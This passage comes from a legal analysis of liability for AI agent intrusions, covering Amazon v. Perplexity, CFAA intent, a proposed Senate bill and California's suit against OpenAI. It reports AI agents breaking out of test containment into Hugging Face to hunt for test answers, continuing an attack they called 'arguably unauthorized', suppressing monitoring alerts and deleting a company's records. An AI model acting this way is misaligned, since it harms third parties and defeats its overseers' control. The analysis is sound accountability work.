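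That would leave only clean-up, which might also be harder than usual. A network of independent copies might have no control server for the FBI to seize. There is also a legal problem. The American rule that lets one judge approve a clean-up across many districts applies to investigations of criminal damage, and if no person committed a crime, it is unclear what the FBI would be investigating. A judge would probably still approve the first warrants, since nobody could rule out a human culprit at the start.

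Defenders would have one advantage. A capable AI model needs far more memory and computing power than a home router has, so the copies would have to run in data centres or on powerful office machines. These are fewer than routers, and their owners are easier to reach. Malware on a router could instead send requests to a model running elsewhere, but defenders could then cut that connection.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

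When an agent enters a computer on someone's behalf, a court has to decide which person or company accessed it. The leading American decision concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can find and buy products on Amazon while the user is logged in. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents did not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

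On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case Power, a rival social network, used Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, to promote itself, and Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that from then on Power needed Facebook's permission as well as the members'.

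The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction against Perplexity on 16 March, a day before it was due to take effect, and heard the appeal in June. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. Judge Eric Tung suggested a different comparison, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. Stockopedia reported that another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

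On 4 August the court overturned the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. They held that the Assistant, "however advanced", was a tool and could not itself be the one accessing Amazon's computers, so it had to be either the user or Perplexity. The Comet browser runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused the messages to go out on Facebook, and the court had assumed without discussion that this was access.

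The claim under California law failed for the same reason, even though that law defines access more broadly. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

The ruling decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether Amazon could sue over the same conduct in contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), or whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the website. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the answer to the second question could change if the agent was more autonomous or the company's servers contacted the website directly.

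Many agents already work that way. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that ChatGPT's agent uses its own virtual computer, so the same purchase might count as the user's access with one product and the developer's with another. He would rather ask on whose behalf the agent was acting. A company would share the user's permission while its agent carried out the user's task, but lose it if the company used the session for its own purposes. This test makes more sense than one based on where the software runs, which most users do not know.

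Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling on 18 August (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, 2026). It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court rejected Amazon's request on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case goes back to the district court.

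### Whether the risk passes to the user

If the user is the one who accesses the website, the user may also be the one who breaks the law. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) makes this point in its headline, which says that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, "But You Might." The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make users criminally liable as Perplexity's accomplices. Their own approach treats users as the main actors instead, which is not obviously safer for users.

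An ordinary shopper faces little criminal risk. She has a valid account, and after *Van Buren* it is doubtful that using forbidden software to reach it is unauthorized access, although the Supreme Court did not settle which kinds of restriction can make access unauthorized. She is more likely to have breached a contract. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Amazon could close these users' accounts, but Wu found nothing in the court record suggesting that it had closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

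The gym case is harder. OpenClaw normally runs on the user's own computer and gets its decisions from a model elsewhere, much as Comet does. An American court that followed the Perplexity ruling might therefore decide that Andrew, rather than Anthropic, had accessed the booking system. But the CFAA also requires that the access be intentional, and Andrew had not intended to cancel a stranger's place. Treating the agent as a tool attributes its actions to a person, but it does not mean that person intended them. So no one may be guilty when an agent does something that would have been a crime if its user had intended it.

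Wu's errand test would not fill this gap. Even if the cancellation went well beyond what Andrew had authorised, it served his errand and not any purpose of Anthropic's.

In a civil suit, the deployer has less protection. According to Baker McKenzie, a California law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A deployer's best defence may therefore depend on what warnings they received.

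### When a deployer can no longer plead ignorance

| What reached the deployer | What it shows they knew | Likely legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| General advice about AI agents | Agents sometimes exceed their instructions | Supports a negligence claim |
| A log entry that nobody read | Nothing, though a careful business might have looked | Supports a negligence claim |
| A message from the agent about what it had done | That particular act | Repeating it becomes a choice |
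| An earlier break-in by the same agent | It could happen again | Evidence of recklessness if nothing changed |
| A letter from the owner of the system | The agent has no permission to be there | Further access may be intentional and unauthorised |

General warnings are now easy to find. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said in February 2026 that the program was for people who "understand the inherent risk nature of LLMs", the language models that agents run on (The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026)). He blamed the main security breaches on users who had not read the guidelines. In August, ASD advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and have a person approve their actions, particularly actions that might affect other people. Someone who ignores this advice is careless, but still knows nothing about any particular break-in.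 Courts will probably expect more care from businesses than from individuals, and more from everyone as such incidents become common knowledge.

Logs give weaker notice than they seem to, because an agent can produce far more entries than anyone will read. OpenAI's specialists saw warning signs and still underestimated them. A business that turned off its logs to avoid learning anything would risk a finding of wilful blindness. It would also struggle to defend a negligence claim since, as Baker McKenzie notes, US federal agencies have urged organisations to log and monitor what their agents do and to limit what those agents can access. Andrew did not have to search any logs, because the agent sent him a WhatsApp message describing what it had done.

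After one incident, the deployer's response matters as much as the incident. Suppose the billing company discovers the hidden instruction, apologises to the hospital and leaves the agent with the same login. If a second theft followed, the company would look reckless. If it had removed the agent's ability to export records and an attacker had found another way to steal them, the second theft would look more like bad luck. Ballard Spahr advises companies that test AI with reduced safeguards to record the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision, because such a record can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. A deployer could do the same. But the record would also prove that the company knew about the risk, so it would help only if the precautions were reasonable and the company had taken them.

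A letter from the hospital would be the clearest notice. In *Power Ventures*, Facebook's demand ended any permission Power might have had. If the hospital told the billing company that its agent was stealing records and must stay out, and the company then sent the agent back in, a prosecutor could argue that this was intentional unauthorised access. Without such a letter, even a reckless company might escape a federal charge, because the CFAA's reckless damage offence still requires intentional access. The company could still owe the hospital a great deal of money.

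## Whether hacking law can reach an AI developer

The need to prove intentional access would also be the main obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies have admitted that their models entered other organisations' computers without permission, and anyone who did the same by hand would probably face charges. But most hacking offences apply only to people who meant to break in, and no evidence has emerged that anybody at either company intended the break-ins.

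### Four offences that might apply

Four offences in the CFAA might apply to a company whose model breaks into a computer during a test. Lawyers refer to them by their paragraph numbers.

| Offence | Conduct | Mental element | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information | Intent to access | The agents copied private data, but there is no sign that an employee intended the access |
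| (a)(5)(A) | Causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command that damages a computer without authorisation | Knowledge of the transmission and intent to cause the damage | OpenAI sent its agents commands, but there is no sign that it wanted any damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intent to access and recklessness about the damage | OpenAI may have been reckless, but there is no sign that an employee intended the access |
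| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intent to access, with no mental element for the damage | No sign that an employee intended the access |

The simplest charge would be (a)(2), because taking information is enough. It usually carries at most a year in prison for a first offence. The maximum rises to five years if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000. Prosecutors might argue that a company testing its product has a commercial purpose.

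The other offences require damage, and copying data does not count. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace its secret credentials and hire outside forensic specialists, according to Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*. The cost of that work counts as loss, but a defence lawyer could dispute whether the agents had damaged anything. Damage would be easier to prove in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case, because the model deleted a real company's records.

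Prosecutors might consider (a)(5)(A) because it does not mention access and because a company that starts a test knowingly sends commands to its model. But they would have to prove that the company meant to cause damage without permission, and OpenAI wanted its agents to attack only a practice target.

Most of the legal debate concerns (a)(5)(B), because it is the only one of the four that mentions recklessness. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes it as having a built-in recklessness standard. That standard applies only to the damage, and the access must be intentional. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network to read a file, and carelessly crashes a server while doing so, commits this offence. Someone who carelessly releases a program commits it only if they also intended the access. To convict an AI company, prosecutors would therefore have to show that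 the company itself, and not just its model, intended to enter the victim's computer.

### The argument for liability

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think prosecutors could at least argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk. The company had deliberately removed the model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it a restricted route to the outside world. The test was meant to find out how dangerous the model was, so OpenAI could hardly claim that it had never considered the danger.

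One of the two cases they cite is *Morris*, in which a court upheld the conviction of a student whose worm had spread between computers without further direction from him. The case helps against a company that says it never chose Hugging Face as a target, because Morris had not chosen his victims individually either. But he released the worm to enter strangers' computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to attack a practice target and tried, however inadequately, to keep them away from everything else.

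The other is *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil suit in Georgia over a remote software update that allegedly damaged a car's system by accident. Cohen and colleagues note that the court found that the car's owner had adequately alleged the required intent. But Porsche had meant to send the update, so its access was deliberate even if the damage was not. The ruling also came at an early stage, when the owner only had to allege the facts, not prove them. Both cases help prosecutors with unintended harm, but neither shows how to prove intent when the access itself was unintended.

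A prosecutor could try to fill that gap by treating the model as the company's tool. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Perplexity case supports part of this argument, because the court held that an AI agent could not itself access a website. The judges in that case had to decide whether Perplexity or its user had accessed the site. In the July intrusion there was no outside user, since OpenAI had set the task and run the agents on its own systems. A court could fairly easily conclude that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's computers, but it would still have to decide whether OpenAI had done so intentionally.

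mortoray (2026), in *Why aren’t AI companies being charged for hacking?*, tries to find the intent in the way companies build their models. This programmer's blog post, which has no legal authority, points out that companies choose the training material, reward some kinds of behaviour, decide what tools a model gets and advertise its ability to test security. It adds that a person who attacks one system and ends up in another still intended to hack.

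The design choices are good evidence that a company wanted a model that could hack, but weaker evidence that it wanted this model to hack Hugging Face or any other real organisation. The point about hitting the wrong system has a similar weakness. Someone who shoots at one neighbour and hits another still meant to shoot a person, which isn't true of someone who hits a neighbour while shooting at a paper target.

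Repeated incidents give prosecutors a better argument. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, believes only the first company to have such an accident could say it did not know a model might behave this way. After several more, Kajunju told CyberScoop, another break-in would be "at a minimum knowing" (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

That probably goes too far. A developer that knows its model might break into a computer is reckless if it tests the model carelessly, but knowledge of a result normally means being practically certain of it, and the CFAA requires intent. The argument is stronger when a company runs many tests. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in 141,006 runs, so a company that repeated those tests unchanged could expect a few more, even though almost every run would be harmless. But courts are unlikely to treat that statistical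 expectation as intent, just as a construction company isn't considered a murderer because it can expect a fatal accident if it puts up enough tall buildings.

### The argument against

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." Kiran Raj, another former senior department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had meant to break into anything (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Raj added that even if an agent intended something, it would be hard to attribute that intent to the company.

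The law's history supports the AI companies. The Senate committee behind the 1986 wording wanted to punish deliberate intrusions, not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones", and carelessness is the main accusation against the companies. The Justice Department's guidance, which Johnson quotes, similarly requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time of the access why it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a week after it had ended, and Anthropic found its first three cases by searching old records.

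Above the Law doubts that OpenAI was even reckless. Removing a model's safeguards is standard practice when testing what it can do, much as a car maker has to crash a car to test it, and OpenAI had tried to keep the model contained. This is a reasonable defence of running the test, but a less convincing one of resuming it on 7 July, two days after staff found evidence that someone had taken control of a shared system.

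The seriousness of the intrusion cannot make up for missing intent. Above the Law contrasts the OpenAI case with that of Aaron Swartz, who faced 13 felony counts for bulk downloading academic articles he was entitled to read. His conduct was arguably far less harmful than breaking into Hugging Face, but he plainly meant to download the articles. Prosecutors and his supporters disagreed about whether he had permission, whereas the problem in prosecuting an AI company is intent.

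Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) divides cases into three kinds. If a user tells an agent to hack, the agent is the user's instrument. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking abilities, a court may ask how foreseeable the break-in was. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its deployer could reasonably have anticipated, proving criminal intent is much harder. Alston & Bird adds that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis.

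OpenAI's case does not quite match any of these. The company gave a clear instruction to hack, but for a target it was allowed to attack, and it had warnings that its containment was weak. Those facts make the intrusion more foreseeable, but foreseeability is normally a test for negligence. Proving that OpenAI should have expected the break-in would not prove that it wanted or ordered one.

Wilful blindness would not help prosecutors much either. Anthropic checked too few of its records, but there is no sign that it did so to avoid discovering break-ins. A company that switched off its monitoring after several incidents would be in a worse position, though prosecutors would still have to show that it intended the access.

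### How a company can have intent

A company has no mind of its own, so American courts look at what its employees did and thought. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway company's conviction for illegal rebates that its employees had given on sugar shipments. Federal courts have since developed the rule that a company can be guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if no senior manager approved it.

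A company can be guilty even if it forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a Hilton purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to an association for attracting conventions to Portland, Oregon. He was violating company policy and his manager's instructions, but Hilton was still liable.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, used this contrast at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the July incident would make them read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant’s own confession of guilt". The substitution does change a lot, because if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to get OpenAI a better test result, the company could have been guilty even if it had told the employee to stay out.

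Software does not fit this rule because it is not an employee. The term "AI agent" can be misleading here, since an agent in law is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a program has no intent that could be attributed to the company. One of OpenAI's agents produced text describing its attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued the attack. That text would have been excellent evidence against the company if an employee had written it, but coming from a model, it is mainly evidence of what the model could infer.

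Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whom Above the Law cites, argue that the law should judge an AI system's intent by how the system functions, without asking whether it has a mind. On that view, a court could find that OpenAI's agents intended to enter Hugging Face. It would then need a rule attributing their intent to OpenAI, because it cannot try the agents. Courts began attributing employees' intent to their employers over a century ago and could in theory do the same for software, but judges normally resolve doubts about criminal law in the defendant's favour.

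Prosecutors might instead combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals that a customer made using several cheques at once. An appeals court held that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, even if no single employee knew everything. That approach could hurt OpenAI, where one team knew about the agents' shared notes and other staff saw the scanning or the outage. Together, these facts might show that the company as a whole understood the risk. They would not show that it intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, because none of those employees intended that.

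The case would be very different if an employee saw an agent inside a stranger's server and let it finish, because someone at the company would then know the access was unauthorised and be choosing to continue it. Prosecutors would therefore look most closely at the company's internal messages and alerts, and at who read them.

### The same gap in Britain

British law leads to much the same result. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires intent to secure unauthorised access, which OpenAI does not appear to have had. The law firm sees a possible gap in the Act because it is unclear when, if ever, recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system would be a crime.

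Section 3 of the Act covers recklessness, but only when the defendant does something they know to be unauthorised. A company is authorised to start a test on its own computers. The same reasoning would protect the staff of the UK AI Security Institute, even though they knew their agents had internet access. British courts have also traditionally looked for intent in someone senior enough to represent the company, so a junior tester's state of mind might not have counted.

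### What prosecutors have chosen to do

On 2 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. It mentions using AI agents to take data that someone then uses for an unlawful purpose. Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies may now face legal exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago".

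The order makes prosecutions of criminals who use AI more likely, but it cannot change what counts as a crime. Alston & Bird notes that the order does not expand the CFAA. The agents' search for test answers would also fit the order's example poorly, because nobody appears to have used the stolen data for a further crime.

Senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for charging the developers. FBI Director Kash Patel called the autonomous attacks "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in September. He said the bureau should use its resources against people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and should not punish those who lawfully created something a criminal later altered. By that standard the FBI would not pursue OpenAI or Anthropic, although no criminal had altered their models. Attorney General Todd Blanche said, less specifically, that the Justice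 Department did not plan to regulate AI but would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law".

Michael Zweiback, who once led the cyber section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, thinks a prosecution is possible. He told the Associated Press that the Justice Department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. If an agent escaped and did substantial damage, he said, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. He did not explain how they would prove that the company intended the access.

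Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, a policy that Bailey helped to develop. It protects people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. OpenAI's test had a safety purpose, but its agents entered Hugging Face to look for answers, so the policy fits the test much better than the break-in. The policy also gives defendants no rights in court. Prosecutors could still consider the company's purpose, as the lawyer Struan Robertson expected prosecutors to do with the BBC's botnet.

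American officials might be less lenient with a foreign company. If a Chinese laboratory's model had broken into Hugging Face during a test, the CFAA would have required the same proof of intent, but officials would have had more reason to doubt the laboratory's explanation and no easy way to examine its records. They could also have imposed sanctions without a trial, as the Treasury did in the 911 S5 case. American developers, by contrast, benefit from political concern about falling behind China. This comparison is speculative, but it suggests that enforcement could depend heavily on whether officials believe a company that says its break-in was an accident.

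As of early December, there appear to be no public criminal charges against an AI developer over the 2026 intrusions. According to Tucker, the FBI had not announced an investigation by 24 September, and there is no sign that it has done so since. A secret investigation remains possible, particularly because Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible.

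As far as is publicly known, Congress has asked OpenAI more questions than prosecutors have. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to midian182 in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had sent a separate letter on 9 September. Senators can hold hearings and refer evidence to the Justice Department, but they cannot bring criminal charges.

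### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley chaired the hearing at which Ohm spoke. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he compared AI agents to other products and argued that their makers should be responsible if a reckless design crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. Ohm agreed that criminal law had a role but said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for humans, could limit it. His remark about the indictment is therefore better read as a criticism of the law than as a claim that OpenAI was guilty under it. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm also wanted strict liability (liability without proof of fault) when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury.

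The next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. The most detailed public summary, the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes separate tests for developers and for operators, the bill's term for those who run an agent.

- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
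- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

Operators and developers would both face criminal and civil liability. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute those who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the CFAA's hacking offences. Giving this power to the states could matter a great deal if federal officials remain reluctant to prosecute. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

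Published descriptions of the tests differ slightly, and much of the bill's reach will depend on its exact wording. Roll Call reported that Hawley wanted to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A user can be reckless without knowing that a break-in will happen, so this test would cover more users than one based on knowledge. But it would cover fewer developers than a test worded as "should have known," the language of negligence, because that would also cover developers who had never thought about the risk.

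It is also unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had, but LaCasse reported only that they planned to. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December.

Many Republicans oppose new regulation. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed at the hearing that the United States had to keep up with China. Trump had met AI executives the day before and preferred a set of voluntary commitments, which he called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary promises would be enough.

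Bailey's objection was more technical. He told Johnson that laws such as the CFAA are supposed to be "technology neutral", and that it was unclear whether changing the law for AI would help. A special offence for AI agents would not cover an ordinary program that escaped from a careless test and did the same damage.

The developer test also depends almost entirely on what "reasonable precautions" means. Any leading AI model can now hack to some extent, and its developer knows it, so that part of the test would exclude very few companies. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download would be especially exposed to liability, because users can remove the safeguards. A court might decide that releasing such a model was itself unreasonable, or that the developer was not responsible for users removing the safeguards. The penalties could also discourage companies from looking for break-ins,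 a serious drawback when their own records are often the only way to discover one. Rewarding companies that report promptly might reduce that risk.

### Whether the bill would have covered the July case

Congress could not use the bill to punish OpenAI for what happened in July, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. But the case is a good test of how the bill would apply to future conduct.

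Under 葉's description of the developer test, prosecutors would no longer need to prove that OpenAI intended the access. They could easily show that the company knew its models could hack, since it was measuring that ability. The trial would be about the company's precautions. OpenAI could point to the lack of direct internet access and to the repairs it made after the outage. Prosecutors would reply that the package service had been a known problem since May and that the company resumed testing on 7 July with a model whose safeguards it had removed. A jury could reasonably convict on that evidence.

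The operator test would be harder to meet. OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, but it did not know they would attack anyone outside the company. If the final wording required only recklessness, the warnings before 7 July would be the most important evidence.

Anthropic would have a better defence, because it believed that its tests had no internet connection. But under a negligence standard, liability depends on what the company should have done, and Anthropic has admitted that it relied largely on one layer of protection and mostly checked the records afterwards. A prosecutor could argue that a reasonable developer would have tested the connection before telling a model to hack.

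A narrower law could make it a crime to deploy software while consciously disregarding a substantial risk that it will break into someone else's computer. Recklessness would then be enough for the access as well as the damage, and the law would not need to mention AI. OpenAI's decision on 7 July might meet that test. Anthropic's error over the internet connection probably would not, unless someone there had suspected that the connection was open. The law would not cover the family with the infected router, because they never deployed the malware.

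## Civil suits and regulators' actions over AI intrusions

Nobody has publicly charged an AI developer over the 2026 intrusions, but California and a small non-profit have sued OpenAI, and several other states are investigating it. A prosecution would probably fail for lack of proof that anyone at the company meant to break in, but most civil claims do not require that proof. OpenAI is also easy to find and able to pay. A judge can order it to change how it runs its tests, while a similar order would have no effect on a botnet operator in hiding.

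### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought two claims against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the BBC thought this was the first suit by a US state over the Hugging Face attack.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice was fraudulent under this law, the state has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any customer lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its internal policies and testing models it had reason to think it couldn't contain. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents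 working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Much will depend on what OpenAI promised. A judge might find a general commitment to safety too vague to mislead anyone, but could check a claim of constant oversight against the company's logs. OpenAI's warnings could help either side. The California Attorney General alleges that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which suggests that it knew the danger. OpenAI could reply that those warnings show it did not hide the risk.

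A **public nuisance** is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water or a passable road, that affects a considerable number of people. California courts have applied the idea broadly. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021, however, a California judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid makers because the local governments suing them had not proved that misleading marketing led to inappropriate prescriptions.

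Bonta must therefore show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public at large, not just the few organisations its agents entered. He argues that any product or service with an internet connection could be at risk. OpenAI will probably answer that Hugging Face's servers are private property and that a possible future attack is not yet an interference with anything. This makes the state's list of other incidents important, which includes incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

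Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. Foreseeability added little to the criminal case, because someone can foresee a break-in without intending it, but it matters much more in a civil suit. In the lead paint case, the companies were liable because they knew of the hazard, and nobody had to prove that they wanted children to be poisoned. If OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and that its test environment leaked, a court could find that it knowingly created the hazard, even though nobody there knew of the attack while it was happening.

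The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the profits from the allegedly unlawful practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI reportedly admitted to, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. But the claim is about deception, so the court might instead count misleading statements or the people who received them. A million violations would cost up to $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, based on the number of misleading communications.

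OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes the last point. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If the suit survives OpenAI's early objections, the state will be able to demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which may be more useful to the state than the penalties.

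### The LASST suit and the other investigations

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) calls the case a landmark. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC thought it was the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

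LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue under that law directly, so LASST relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. A private claimant using this route must have lost money or property and cannot win damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the organisation was responding to the misconduct and not just preparing to sue.

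LASST's harder problem is showing that OpenAI knew, because the hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer, or causes access to it, without permission. LASST can argue that OpenAI caused the access by running the agents. OpenAI has no outside user to blame, unlike Perplexity when the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claim under the same law. The injunction LASST wants has a similar weakness. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" computers without authorisation, which OpenAI could say it has never done. An order to test the containment before every experiment would protect more people. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

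On 3 August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They told the company to keep everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion and warned that it may have broken state and federal law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Three weeks later Alabama, one of the 15, sent a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

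Delaware has also subpoenaed OpenAI, and it has leverage that Alabama lacks because OpenAI is incorporated there. Delaware's attorney general let the company restructure in 2025 only after it accepted conditions on safety and on the non-profit's control.

| Action | What it seeks | Last publicly known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 states, 3 August | Answers and preserved evidence | Letter sent |
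| Alabama investigation, 24 August | Answers about oversight and safeguards | Subpoena issued |
| Delaware investigation | Information from OpenAI | Subpoena issued |
| Florida's suit, filed in June | Since 28 September, a temporary ban on developing models without independent oversight | Request for the ban filed |
| LASST's suit, 29 September | An injunction | Complaint filed |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed by 30 September | Information on consumer risks at several AI companies | Investigation |
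| California's suit, 16 November | Injunction, profits and penalties | Complaint filed |

As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable for the intrusions. At least eight states are also suing the company over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users, but those cases do not involve hacking.

### What a victim would have to prove

Hugging Face could bring a stronger claim than LASST because the agents broke into its own servers. To win a negligence suit, it would have to prove the same four things as the hospital suing the family over their router, but most of them would be easier to prove.

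In California, everyone has a duty by default to take ordinary care not to injure others. The family could blame a criminal stranger, but no such person came between OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI started the test and ran the agents.

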